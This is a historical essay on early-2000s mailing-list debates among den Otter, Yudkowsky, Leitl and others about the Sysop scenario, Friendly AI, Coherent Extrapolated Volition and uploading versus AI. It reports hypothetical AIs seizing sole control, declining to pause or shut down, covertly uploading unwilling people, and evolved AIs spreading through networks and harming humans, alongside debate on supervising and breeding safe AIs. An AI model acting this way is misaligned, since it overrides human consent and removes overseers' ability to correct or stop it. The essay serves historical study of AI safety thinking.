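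Den Otter suggested building several Sysops, perhaps three to ten, that would act only on a majority vote, as the multiple computers in airliners do. Yudkowsky dismissed the idea and asked what a designer could do with a group of minds that she could not do with one. If each Sysop had a 10% chance of going wrong (an invented figure) and three Sysops failed independently, the chance that at least two would go wrong is 2.8%. If they all went wrong together because they shared a mistaken design, the chance would still be 10%. Yudkowsky was therefore too dismissive, since several Sysops would protect against random faults. But they would do little about a programming team's mistake unless separate teams designed them and avoided making the same mistake.

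### Would its goals last?

Den Otter also thought that a goal such as helping humans flourish was arbitrary, like a favourite colour. He accepted that a superintelligence might keep a sentimental attachment to humans, but he would be very surprised if most did. Yudkowsky replied that survival was no less arbitrary as an ultimate goal. He added that an AI whose goal was to protect humans would be irrational to destroy them because they endangered that goal, especially if they could not escape its control.

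This answers den Otter's usual claim that any superintelligence would eliminate potential rivals. On 15 March den Otter accepted that there should be no problem as long as the AI kept its original goals. He feared it might abandon them, either because of a glitch or because of some process in alien minds that nobody yet understood. Three days later Yudkowsky described worries about interference from other ultimate goals as "legitimate", so the two men were closer on this point than the tone of their messages suggests.

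Yudkowsky and den Otter still disagreed about how long the danger would last. Yudkowsky had written that if the Sysop did not turn on people in the first few hours, they would be "safe forever". Den Otter objected that a few hours might be thousands or even millions of years to such a fast mind, long enough to change beyond recognition. He also thought it almost mathematically certain that a longer life gave more chances for something to go wrong. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to work through all the reasoning relevant to its basic goals fairly quickly, after which any revisions would be tiny.

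Both could be right about the mathematics. Suppose the Sysop has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in its first century. If the chance stays the same every century, failure becomes more likely than not within 70,000 years. If it halves each century, the total chance of failure never exceeds one in 500. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the danger falling quickly. The risk that new arguments will change the Sysop's mind could plausibly fall quickly if the number of relevant arguments is limited. It is less clear that the risk of hardware faults would fall quickly, although he believed that an intelligent, self-improving system would learn to overcome those too.

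Even if the danger fell quickly, people would have to survive the first few hours to benefit, and they would have no way to intervene if the Sysop turned on them.

Den Otter also saw an apparent contradiction in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky believed that only an unrestricted superintelligence could discover objective morality, if it existed. Yet he proposed to impose a rule against harming others, as though he already knew what was right. Yudkowsky replied that his instructions were only suggestions, for use if the AI discovered no other motives.

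This removes the contradiction but weakens the offer. The Sysop would upload and protect den Otter unless it discovered a morality that required something else, and Yudkowsky himself still considered an AI's motives a coin flip.

### A temporary Sysop

Den Otter proposed a compromise in which AIs would upload everyone equally and then shut down, but only as a last resort. Under this proposal, Yudkowsky would go ahead with his research but leave the final steps until it was clear that neither uploading nor escape into space, perhaps in separate capsules, would succeed. Den Otter's examples of sufficiently desperate situations were self-copying nanomachines already consuming a planet and life support failing on a space station.

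Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea, in which a seed AI might upload humanity and then pause before it could discover an objective morality. People would have "a couple of thousand subjective millennia" to enjoy themselves before the AI continued. He was willing to allow a few hours of ordinary time for this, so the uploads would have to run several billion times faster than human brains.

He doubted that the AI would pause, because it would not yet know whether an objective morality existed. It would reason that if it upgraded itself a little further, it could be sure it was doing the right thing. Yudkowsky thought this reasoning was correct. He trusted an instruction only if it fitted the rest of the AI so well that the AI would recreate it if somebody removed it.

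This condition is much stricter than momentum, his suggestion the day before that a goal could last simply because nothing displaced it. With momentum alone, an instruction to shut down might last as well as an instruction to protect people. Under the stricter condition, the shutdown instruction would be less stable, because an AI that cared enough about people to upload them all safely would see that shutting down might leave them to kill one another. Den Otter's temporary Sysop would have to value people's safety until the last upload was complete and then stop valuing it.

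But the condition also makes Yudkowsky's plan harder. Programmers could not secure den Otter's future just by telling the AI to upload him. They would have to create a mind that would think of uploading him without being told to, and by March 2000 nobody knew how to do that.

### Would uploads need a Sysop anyway?

Yudkowsky argued that den Otter's group would end up building a permanent Sysop themselves. If a thousand uploads set out into space on separate hardware, and attack proved stronger than defence, they would fight until one was left. They would be better off with a peace treaty that divided resources equally and kept them from harming one another.

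The uploads could not trust one of their own members to enforce the treaty. A subscriber who signed himself "sayke" asked what would happen if he wanted to be the treaty. Yudkowsky answered that he did not trust sayke, could not see his source code, and almost certainly would not trust him even after reading it. The uploads would therefore need an AI, as Yudkowsky had originally proposed. He added that if free superintelligences could live peacefully without a Sysop, the Sysop should be able to see this and release them.

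Den Otter still preferred mutually assured destruction, though he admitted it was not very stable. But he conceded that the two plans were converging "in a way", at least for the time being. He said the main question now was how intelligent the Sysop should be.

This was the most successful part of Yudkowsky's case. If uploads also needed an AI to keep the peace, den Otter could not reject the Sysop merely because he distrusted AI. Uploading first still had one advantage, because people who had uploaded would be faster and could study a proposed Sysop for years of their own time before handing over control. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a few programmers with ordinary brains would have to get the Sysop right for everyone else.

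### Would people accept such control?

Den Otter asked the list to imagine a government that gave everyone a chip implant to monitor their behaviour and correct it whenever they tried to harm someone. He expected most subscribers to be outraged, and asked why the same system would be acceptable if a superintelligence ran it.

Yudkowsky replied that human governments were untrustworthy because humans had evolved to be corruptible and had a terrible record. He argued that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to "start lusting after human women". This is a good reply to the claim that power would corrupt a Sysop as it corrupts people, but an AI can have the wrong goals from the start. The reply also does not address den Otter's point about rights, since a person may reasonably object to a guard she can never dismiss, even an honest one.

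Later in the exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that life inside a Sysop would be no less free than life in a universe where several Powers each had an area nobody else could enter. Den Otter preferred separate areas because he would at least be master of his own territory. Under a Sysop, he said, you would "carry your own partial prison around in your head". Yudkowsky told him to think of the Sysop as an operating system, not an enemy.

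Den Otter's image is not quite accurate, because the API would block harmful acts and leave thoughts alone. But a Sysop that also ran the uploads' hardware could change their thoughts if its goals ever changed. Den Otter therefore had reason to want some distance from a potential enemy, though Yudkowsky doubted that any distance would protect him from a hostile Power.

### From an instruction to a prediction

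Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) describes the Sysop more fully. A superintelligent AI would develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, become or build a Sysop, and spread microscopic machines across the Earth. It would then let everyone choose between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth.

Yudkowsky also suggested a way to keep uploads from copying themselves into poverty, as they do in Hanson's scenario. Anyone who created a new person might have to give that person enough computing power to live on. The number of people could then grow only as fast as their resources allowed.

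He had two reasons for expecting a single Sysop instead of many independent communities, each with its own superintelligence. He thought one of those superintelligences would eventually turn aggressive and consume everyone without strong enough defences. If the communities had perfect defences, a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of minds inside one, and nobody outside could rescue them.

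But Yudkowsky now said that a Friendly AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether there should be a Sysop, based on its moral principles and on facts that humans might not know. If somebody showed that the two dangers were not real, or that a Sysop would not help, he would have no reason to expect one. In March 2000 he had offered den Otter an instruction telling the AI to upload him, but in 2001 he was predicting what a benevolent AI would probably do. An AI with this freedom could correct its designers' mistakes, but den Otter could be less sure of getting what he wanted.

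In August 2001 one contributor to the Extropians list compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because he needs accurate information about everyone's preferences, which no human ruler can have. The contributor also feared that a Sysop might keep humanity within a limited space for security and then meet a threat it could not handle, whereas dispersal might have saved some people. A defender of the scenario answered that the Sysop would warn everyone, that it would exist only if a Friendly AI thought it best, and that the AI could later change its mind. A superintelligence might well know more about people's preferences than a human despot could, but a warning would be of little use to people who had nowhere else to go.

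On 6 December Yudkowsky wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He said that a substantial minority of people, including leading Extropians, could not stop picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief who granted or withheld favors. In a second message he wrote that the scenario's only use had been to show that a war among superintelligences was not an unsolvable problem. He had stopped promoting the scenario, but he did not say it would fail.

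### Leitl's objection to enforcement

The subject came up again in June 2002, when Yudkowsky and Leitl were arguing about whether to delay AI. Leitl objected less to the rules an AI might choose than to how it would enforce them. On 9 June he wrote that an AI that controlled the hardware would be like a local god, and that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". He preferred the ordinary enforcement of consensus because no participant was omnipotent.

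Yudkowsky replied, "Are the laws of physics intrinsically evil?" They too control everyone absolutely and allow no exceptions. The comparison shows that an unbreakable limit need not be a moral wrong. But nobody chose the law of gravity, and gravity has no goals that could change. In December Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence's motives could be as solid and impartial as physical law. If people knew this was true of a particular Sysop, they would have much less to fear from it. Leitl doubted that anyone could know it in advance, because the AI would have to grow through stages no human could foresee.

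Society threatens a gunman with life in prison. Yudkowsky argued that a Sysop would instead give him an error message, which would be more effective and involve no retribution. Yudkowsky also could not see why making slavery impossible should be worse than outlawing it imperfectly.

This is persuasive when the rule is a good one, but imperfect enforcement gives people a chance to resist a bad one. United States law in the 1850s required citizens to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and some citizens hid them instead, which perfect enforcement would have prevented. Leitl made the related point that enforcing a fixed consensus with an iron fist would lead to stagnation.

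Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would examine its programmers' moral judgements, work out the process that produced them, and adopt that process instead of a fixed consensus. Its morality could then keep improving as theirs did. This would prevent stagnation if the AI learned the process correctly, but a mistake in learning it would be harder to correct because nobody could disobey the AI.

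Yudkowsky did accept one limit on enforcement. Leitl had described a system that might block a harmful act or adjust a person's planning so that she never attempted it, and he said the difference did not matter for his argument. Yudkowsky thought it mattered a great deal. He had no objection to blocking the act, but he called altering the person's thoughts "entirely evil".

### The programmers' influence

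Leitl also charged that a "very small group" would write its own idea of consensus into an AI and impose it on everyone through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky called this a misrepresentation. He wrote on 8 June that any personal influence was undue when humanity's entire future was at stake. He argued that even a two-thirds majority of all sentient beings could make moral errors or have no right to impose its view, so the AI had to be an independent moral thinker, more than a proxy for its programmers.

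The programmers would serve only as sample humans. If one of them despised a particular religion, an AI that copied her opinions would despise it too, but one that had learned how people recognize and correct prejudice might see that her opinion was unfair and that having built the AI didn't entitle her to extra weight. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should have no special reason to listen to him if Leitl was saner than he was.

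Leitl still objected that creating a seed AI would itself be a large and irreversible influence on humanity's future, and he trusted no human with a decision on that scale. Yudkowsky had answered the charge that his group intended to impose its own opinions, but the programmers would still decide which examples the AI learned from, how it separated a personal quirk from a shared human value, and when it was ready. If they made a mistake in any of these decisions, they could shape the future without intending to.

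Yudkowsky also complained that Leitl kept confusing Friendly AI with the Sysop. He said a Friendly AI did not have to rule anything and could be less intelligent than most other minds, or equal to them. His group would build a seed AI that could serve as a sole controlling power if necessary, but he thought humans should not decide whether it did. Leitl answered that people who create the decision-maker have made a decision themselves.

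Yudkowsky was right that Friendly AI and the Sysop are separate ideas, so an objection to the Sysop is not automatically an objection to Friendly AI. But the distinction did not answer Leitl's objection, because Yudkowsky had written a year earlier that a benevolent superintelligence would probably create a Sysop. His group would therefore knowingly be building something likely to take control, and the rest of humanity would have had no vote on whether to build it.

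## What did the Singularity Institute and the SL4 list say about uploads from 2000 to 2004?

Yudkowsky chose AI over uploading before he had a theory of how to make an AI benevolent. He developed one at the Singularity Institute. In the 1990s he had thought that a superintelligence would discover the right goals by itself. By 2001 he thought its designers had to give it a way to find them, and by 2004 he wanted it to start from the wishes of humanity. The Institute worked on AI throughout, mostly because of the arguments about timing that he had already made to den Otter.

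### From goals an AI finds to goals people design

In September 1997, during a discussion of uploading, Yudkowsky wrote that the human urge to survive and the ethics of conscious continuity must come from completely different sources. He said that if something people found abhorrent turned out to be wrong, it would be "by purest coincidence". Anyone who believed this had no reason to favour an upload for starting out with human feelings, because those feelings were no guide to what was right.

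On 26 March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't worried about human uploads and was only pointing out that den Otter had no chance of being first. That July, den Otter described the AI plan as creating a seed superintelligence and hoping it would be benevolent, which he called "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to stop or slow down the Singularity.

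Den Otter's description was fair. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote of a seed AI that would improve itself until it "can decide what to do next", which leaves the choice of goals to the AI. The revision of 25 April 2001 kept the phrase, although he had by then marked much of the plan as obsolete. An early notice on the Foresight Institute's website described the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. It also mentioned research on "goal architectures for benevolence". The Institute had thus added a theory of goals to Yudkowsky's existing plan.

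Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* came out on 15 June 2001, seven weeks after that last revision of the plan. It separates the problem of creating a mind from the question of whether that mind will benefit the world. In 2008, Yudkowsky described his earlier belief that a superintelligence would automatically do what was right as a serious mistake.

Friendly AI could not have been Yudkowsky's original reason for preferring AI to uploads, because he already held that preference when he thought an AI's goals would turn out well on their own. A reason found later may still be a good one. But he kept the preference after deciding that the goals would not turn out well on their own. That change made building an AI a much harder task, so he needed to compare it with uploading again.

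### Goals that an AI can correct

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by behaviour. A Friendly AI would benefit humans and not harm them, and would continue to do so however far it advanced beyond the point where it could make real-world plans. He ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long term. As in his offer to den Otter, he did not rely on force either. The AI therefore had to have good goals of its own, even though its programmers might be wrong about which goals were good.

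He illustrated the problem with an imaginary planet where the Dexters, who want everyone to drive on the right, fight the Sinisters, who want everyone to drive on the left. Both call it a moral question, but each group holds its view because it thinks its side of the road causes fewer accidents, and it wants fewer accidents because it values human life. An AI that copied a Dexter's opinion would keep traffic on the right forever, but one that understood the reasons for it would look at the accident figures and might then do the opposite of what its programmer had told it.

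To make this possible, the AI would treat its goals as a best guess about something outside itself, which the document calls external reference semantics. The AI could then weigh what a programmer said about right and wrong against other evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that programmers judge correctly 80% of the time. One says an action is right, and the AI, which had no opinion before, becomes 80% confident. If a second programmer, judging independently, says it is wrong, the AI's confidence falls back to 50%, and it has a reason to ask more questions before it acts. An AI with the first programmer's opinion built in as its goal would treat the second programmer as an obstacle.

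By the same reasoning, if a programmer mistypes an instruction, the AI should ask what she meant, because a typing error is not evidence about what is right. In Yudkowsky's ideal, a perfect Friendly AI would act rightly even if one programmer had the wrong idea of right action, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them did. If a later researcher showed that the whole approach was misconceived, the AI would redesign itself accordingly. Yudkowsky put off the question of whether an AI so open to philosophical argument would have a more fragile morality.

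In April 2002 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he only needed to get the structure right, and that "the *AI* is the one who has to get the content right." This makes the programmers' moral opinions less important, but a great deal then depends on their getting the structure right.

Uploads keep one advantage under this theory, since a scan would copy the moral sense that a programmer has to understand and write. But *Creating Friendly AI* also has a long chapter on traits that evolution gave humans and that an AI need not have, including selfishness, retaliation and beliefs biased towards the believer. An AI would not hit back when hit, for example, unless its makers gave it that reflex. An upload would start with these vices as well as the human moral sense, while Yudkowsky's AI would start with neither. The choice therefore depends partly on whether it is easier to write a moral sense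 or to keep the vices of a very powerful person in check, and in 2001 nobody had tried either.

### Why the Institute worked on AI

The Institute explained its choice of AI to the public on its website. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced twelve short introductory articles, including ones on uploading and "AI as a Singularity strategy". In May 2004 the Institute's new executive director, Tyler Emerson, sent SL4 its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), which included an explanation of why the Institute's research focused on AI.

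The Institute's answer compared AI with neuroelectronics (electronic devices connected to the brain). The Institute thought that AI was easier to start work on, that a small or medium-sized organization could do more to advance it, and that partial successes in AI would bring more benefit. Its best guess was also that AI would arrive before brain-computer interfaces. It would have branched out if it had had enough money to support several projects fully.

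None of these reasons is that an AI would be safer than an enhanced or uploaded human. The answer does not mention emulation, though another part of the bulletin lists very detailed brain scans "followed by computer emulation" among the possible routes to the Singularity. It adds that some routes would probably arrive much earlier than others.

The argument for safety followed from the forecast. If AI was going to arrive before uploads, anyone who wanted the Singularity to go well had to make sure that the AI was Friendly. This is a better argument than the ones Yudkowsky used against den Otter, because even someone who preferred uploads could accept it if they did not expect uploads in time.

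But the Institute concluded from the same forecast both that people who wanted to speed up the Singularity should speed up AI and that people who wanted to protect it should work on Friendliness. These aims can conflict, since faster progress in AI leaves less time to finish the theory of Friendliness. The forecast supports working on Friendliness whether or not one accepts the first conclusion.

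The Institute's finances clearly supported the argument about small organizations. The bulletin lists about $9,000 in donations for March and April 2004, of which one donor gave $7,000. The Institute was looking for people to match another $10,000 so that it could pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. That was enough to support someone thinking about goal systems, but far too little for a brain-scanning laboratory.

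The Institute had also become more cautious. Yudkowsky had written in the 2000 plan that there was too little time to be picky. By May 2004 the Institute said that its AI design was nearly complete but that the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. Its policy was not to start a project that carried a major risk to humanity's existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. The Institute was now prepared to delay its own AI, as den Otter and Leitl had wanted, but to work out the theory of Friendliness rather than to wait for uploads.

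Its forecast about brain-computer interfaces has been correct so far. Surgeons have given paralysed people implants that let them control computers, but nobody has used one to make a healthy person more intelligent than everyone else.

### Other routes on the lists

SL4 subscribers also discussed a route to the Singularity that required neither scanning a brain nor building a new mind. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen, a software engineer who took part in both lists, mentioned that his first paper on the Singularity was lost. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it. *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) surveyed the ways a Singularity might come about. Clemmensen told SL4 that when he wrote it he thought people needed new peripherals, but that he changed his mind shortly afterwards.

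Clemmensen had told the Extropians list in May 1998 that the first superintelligence would very likely be "a collaboration between one human and a computer". It could improve its computer half quickly, so he saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence, or an independent AI, before the first one had taken over the world. He thought it might then decide to do without its human half, and that no human could analyse that decision.

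If Clemmensen was right, people like den Otter and Yudkowsky were preparing for the wrong event. But his route offers little protection to anyone else. The human partner can restrain the computer only while she understands what it is doing and it still needs her. As the computer takes over more of the thinking, its goals increasingly outweigh hers, and the partners end up with the problem Friendly AI was meant to solve.

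In July 2001, J. R. Molloy, a subscriber to the Extropians list, claimed that any system able to upload someone would have powers one might call godlike. Anders Sandberg, then a computational neuroscience researcher in Stockholm, replied by describing a system without such powers. A machine would cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph each one. A program would turn the photographs into a model of every neuron, with each neuron divided into compartments, and another program would run the model. He thought none of this required even human-level AI, though some extra intelligence might help in recognizing patterns. To find out whether the procedure had worked, he would ask the upload whether it felt the same as before.

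Molloy compared this to imagining a magic pot and said that nobody could build the hardware for a full human upload. Sandberg answered that nobody could build a carbon nanotube tower into orbit either, and that the reason was a lack of materials, not of intelligence. Molloy replied that Sandberg was the one indulging in imaginary technology.

Sandberg had the stronger argument about intelligence. His description also weakens Yudkowsky's 1999 claim that a faithful upload needs a superhuman observer, because each step he describes extends what laboratories already did with small pieces of tissue. It does not establish whether the upload would be faithful, since an upload whose character had changed slightly might not notice.

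Molloy's argument about hardware was stronger, and Yudkowsky agreed that uploading would take a lot of computing power. In April 2002 he recommended a neuroscience paper on information processing in single neurons to anyone "wondering why uploading is so computationally expensive". This is a milder form of Stross's objection. If neurons process information in complicated ways in their branches, a simulation needs Sandberg's compartments. If each neuron needed a thousand compartments (an invented figure), and each compartment took as much computation to simulate as a simple neuron, the delay would be about 20 years, compared with the 66 to 80 that Stross's figures imply.

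In October 2004 an SL4 contributor gave a different reason for preferring designed minds. He considered human subjective experience a flaw because he thought it was irrational and came from people's poor ability to observe their own minds. He argued that an AI that could inspect itself completely would have an enormous advantage, which he called "about a third of the basis for seed AI", and would achieve its goals more efficiently. That efficiency is desirable only if the AI's goals are good. An upload would start with the same poor ability to observe her own mind as other people, though with the right software she might learn to study her own neurons.

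### Would a Friendly AI upload people who refused?

In April 2002 the Extropians discussed whether a benevolent superintelligence might upload people without telling them. Yudkowsky had written that any true superintelligence could do it so smoothly that nobody noticed. He knew of only one person, Michael Anissimov, who talked about uploading unwilling people to save computing resources, and he thought that doing so would violate Friendliness. The Institute appointed Anissimov as its advocacy director two years later.

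In *Definitions of friendliness?*, Corbin (2002) objected that everyone would be better off uploaded, "whether they realize it or not". At the very least, he wrote, the AI could give people a life they could not tell apart from their present one, with no danger of its ending. Leitl took the disagreement as proof that no consensus existed on what Friendliness meant.

Yudkowsky answered that uploading people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be "friendly, but not Friendly". He said the same of an AI that took 99% of the universe for itself and helped the humans who lived in the remaining 1%. He told Leitl that he had never claimed there was a consensus, and that with the right structure an AI would not need one. This is consistent with his theory, but it left him in an awkward position, because if the AI was to decide what Friendliness required, he could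 not promise that it would agree with him about consent, and it might agree with Corbin instead.

Yudkowsky (2003) later joked about the problem in *HUMOR*, which gave SL4 a table of 28 ways a Friendly AI might go wrong, for players of a role-playing game to choose from by rolling dice. In one, the AI asks whether it should help a tribe that needs medical help but has never heard of video cameras and would be terrified of the AI's. The tribe's members would almost certainly come to see that the cameras were harmless. Anyone who says yes is "quietly, seamlessly, invisibly uploaded".

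The joke is a fair reply to Corbin, because people who would overrule a stranger's fear on the grounds that they know better have accepted the principle by which a superintelligence would overrule their own. In another entry, every human gets full control of the system at the same moment, and a war begins. This is roughly den Otter's synchronized uploading, extended to the whole world.

### Whose wishes should the AI follow?

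By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a new proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that it should begin by working out what humanity would want. He defined "volition" as what a person would choose if she were better informed. In his example, Fred decides to take box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his volition is to have box B.

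The AI would do something similar for everyone, on much harder questions. It would start with knowledge of each person, which might include "a complete readout of your brain-state" or an approximate model of the mind. It would then predict what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would act only where the predicted wishes agreed. Agreement depended on how strong and clear the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

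This changed the programmers' role. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI would learn from them as fallible samples of humanity. In the new proposal, it would consult humanity itself, which partly answered Leitl's charge that a very small group would impose its own idea of consensus. The programmers would still choose how to predict people's wishes, and a different method might lead to different predictions. Yudkowsky allowed the method to rewrite itself if people's volition called for that, but the revision would have to be judged by the existing method.

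The proposal also reversed Yudkowsky's 1997 view that human feelings were irrelevant to ethics except by coincidence, since the AI would now have only those feelings to start from. But he wanted it to be guided by what people wish they were, which he called "humane", rather than by what they are, which he called "human". If a man hates his neighbour enough to kill him but wishes to be free of hatred, his volition is to leave the neighbour alone. An upload of the same man would have both the hatred and the wish, and he would choose which to act on.

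The prediction has much in common with uploading. Both require a complete readout of a brain, and the predicted person, who knows more and thinks faster, is what an upload might hope to become. But the predicted person would exist only as a forecast and would hold no power. This gave Yudkowsky an answer to the problem of drift, in which an upload's values change a little with every upgrade. He proposed to measure the "distance" between a person's present self and her predicted one by how hard it would be to explain the predicted self's wishes to the present self. The greater the distance, the less the AI should do on the predicted self's instructions, though it should still listen to her warnings. If people's distant future selves had an 80% chance of placing enormous value on cheesecake, he wrote, that might not justify filling the world with it, but it probably would justify stopping anyone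 from destroying the cheesecakes that already existed.

Nothing similar restrains an upgraded upload, because she acts on her new values as soon as she has them. But Yudkowsky called his measures ad hoc, expected to replace them, and gave no method for calculating them. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely", with the AI suspending itself or calling a programmer.

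An AI's model of a person might itself be a person if it were detailed enough to predict reliably what that person wanted. Yudkowsky's table of failures includes an AI that imagines people who are real and conscious, and who die when it stops thinking about them. There are a thousand times as many of them as there are humans who have ever lived. An AI that ran complete models of six billion brains to find out what people wanted might be uploading all of humanity without asking.

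The proposal also left the issue Corbin had raised unresolved. Suppose a woman refuses to upload because she is sure, mistakenly, that the copy would not be her. She decides to stay as she is, but her volition, like Fred's, might be the opposite. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should give way if Fred heard the argument and still disagreed, because people are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He did not extend this rule to a superintelligence. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he wrote. Whether the woman kept her body would depend on how much weight her wish to decide for herself carried in the prediction.

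Yudkowsky considered all this the easier part of the work, and thought the hard part was giving an AI any goal that would not automatically kill everyone. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He now thought that more computing power would not help with this problem, but would steadily reduce the skill needed to build an AI that would wipe out humanity. He later wrote on his website that the Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", the trend in computer hardware that his 1996 essay had started from.

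His reason for hurrying had also changed, from wanting AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons in 1999 to wanting a Friendly AI in 2004 before somebody else "throws something together" that could improve itself and do nothing else.

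## How did Eugen Leitl think uploads could protect people from AI?

Leitl also feared that somebody would throw together a self-improving AI, perhaps almost by accident. He wanted to turn people into uploads that were fast and efficient enough to hold their own against it, and to keep AI from arriving first. On 1 May 2001, Damien Broderick asked him on the Extropians list what being ready for AI would mean. Leitl answered that it meant making humanity less vulnerable.

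### Unused computing power

Leitl argued that hardware was improving much faster than people's ability to write software for it. More and more powerful, well-connected computers were running bloated, faulty programs and doing far less than they could. He expected the gap to widen as engineers developed molecular electronics and chips whose circuits a program could rearrange.

Leitl had said the day before that the human mind cannot handle billions of simultaneous operations, so people could not close the gap by writing better programs. Artificial evolution avoids this problem because random variation and selection can produce a program that nobody understands. If someone bred the core of an AI this way and released it into the network, deliberately or by mistake, it could quickly spread through the unused capacity, and people might die as a side effect. Leitl suspected that something similar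 had happened at the origin of life, when the first organisms consumed the chemistry that came before them.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a well-adapted program could do a thousand times as much useful work as ordinary software on the same computer. Hardware that doubles in power every two years would take about 20 years to improve that much.

Leitl therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that AI was easier than uploading. Yudkowsky, who had made his own argument for this from computing power in 1999, concluded that careful people should build AI first, while Leitl concluded that they should hold it back. They differed mainly because they expected different kinds of AI to work. Leitl thought a mind was too complex for people to write explicitly, so any successful AI would be bred, and he knew of no way to ensure that a bred AI stayed friendly.

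Leitl (2000) guessed that Yudkowsky avoided evolutionary algorithms for the same reason. But he thought natural selection would also act on Yudkowsky's design once the AI began to rewrite itself. The danger is serious if many different copies of the AI compete, and smaller if a single AI checks each revision against its goals.

Anders Sandberg objected that Leitl had assumed a sudden jump in the quality of software. If hardware progress slowed for a while, companies would have good reason to use their existing machines better, and software might catch up gradually. Leitl admitted the assumption and gave two reasons for it. First, evolution could improve the mutation procedure, the rule that decides which changes to try. A better rule finds useful changes faster, including further improvements to the rule. Second, a program spreading through the network could take over other people's computers.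 He added that if some unfashionable method began to give very good results, everyone would rush to adopt it, and there would be no explosion.

Sandberg had experimented with evolving mutation procedures and found it very hard. He argued that a good procedure for one problem is usually poor for another, and said he had seen no evidence that computing power alone produced smarter behaviour. Leitl conceded much of this. He said that existing evolutionary algorithms were too crude to deserve the name, called his own account of what biology did differently "pure speculation", and thought that getting past the barrier might take several decades of hard work. At the end of the month Leitl (2001), in *AIs on the Internut*, wrote that the network at the time did not look dangerous, and put his concern several decades in the future. He still thought the experiment was too dangerous to try.

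Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, doubted that an evolved AI would lead to a Singularity, because it would be a cryptic mess that was hard to improve. Leitl replied that it would be a large population of cryptic messes, all rewriting themselves and the hardware they ran on. His reply is reasonable, since a program can test changes on copies of itself without understanding why they work. But blind trials are slow, so Sullivan's objection is a reason to expect the Singularity to begin more gradually.

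AI's later development closely resembles the exception Leitl gave Sandberg. Neural networks were unfashionable for years, but after they won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, researchers and companies rushed to adopt them. This used up spare computing power in public, over more than a decade, largely on hardware that companies bought for the purpose. Developers train these networks by calculating how to adjust each number in them, which is far more efficient than random mutation. Leitl was right, though, that people would not write the most capable AI by hand. In April 2001 he had described how people might define a goal, or teach it interactively, and let the system find the pattern of "little integers" that achieved it. That roughly describes how developers train neural networks.

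### Immature and mature uploads

Leitl's plan depended on a distinction between two kinds of upload. Molloy asked him to explain it in September 2000, in the Extropians thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

Leitl described an immature upload as a fully detailed emulation of a person's neurons, based more or less directly on a scan of the brain. It might live forever and would have far more control over itself and its simulated surroundings than a biological person, but would otherwise be "very human". It would also be slow and use a lot of power. The brain has no tidy structure that an engineer can separate from its biology, so the emulation has to compute the electrical and chemical activity of each cell. An AI bred on the same computer would not need to do this, because it would have evolved to suit the machine. Leitl thought the AI would be more efficient by many orders of magnitude.

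A mature upload has made extensive edits to the scanned data, or has evolved from it, and runs in a form that suits the hardware. It needs a fraction of the resources and thinks 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a human. At the lower speed it would live through a year in less than nine hours, and at the higher speed in about half a minute. Leitl also defined maturity by strength: AIs made by evolutionary algorithms could not wipe out a population of mature uploads, and the two could coexist in a stable balance. (He wrote "mature AIs" here, apparently by mistake for "mature uploads".)

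Only the second, re-encoded kind of upload could protect anyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a computer able to run one immature upload at normal speed could run a thousand evolved AIs, each thinking a thousand times faster. In one day the AIs would do more than 2,700 years of thinking. Leitl accepted that early uploads would lose such a contest, because they would still carry the baggage of biological evolution. The vulnerability window would therefore stay open after the first upload. AI would have to wait until someone also learned how to re-encode a human mind, and Leitl said that people had very little idea how to do that.

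This requirement removes much of the appeal of uploading. Hanson had argued that an uploader can copy a mind without knowing how it works, but that is true only of immature uploads. To re-encode a mind efficiently, researchers have to know which details of the brain they can leave out, and that knowledge would also help an AI designer. Leitl's other route to maturity was to evolve the upload, which would mean developing the method he most feared AI researchers using.

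A mature upload might also be much less human. Leitl expected competition to push uploads and AIs towards the same form until nobody could tell them apart. He offered this as the solution, because people who had become the same kind of mind as the AIs could not fall victim to them. But the usual reason for trusting an upload is that it starts as a copy of a person. By the time it was strong enough to defend anyone, it would have gone through editing that might change its values.

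### Could people breed only friendly AIs?

Molloy thought the problem had a simple solution. On 5 September 2000 he proposed that developers copy their first AI into millions of competing programs, let the friendliest reproduce and terminate the rest. He said that after many generations, AIs cleverer than humans would be more trustworthy than any person. He later added that AI would go through many stages before it reached the human level, so developers would have many chances to remove unfriendly prototypes.

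Leitl asked how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would turn hostile in any situation. He also asked whether a maltreated or sick dog had ever bitten Molloy. The question was fair, since dogs too have been bred for docility over many generations. In a second message he raised undecidability, the mathematical result that no general procedure can determine from a program's code what it will do in every case. Someone might still prove that a particular program is safe, but this would be hard if its code had evolved to be unreadable.

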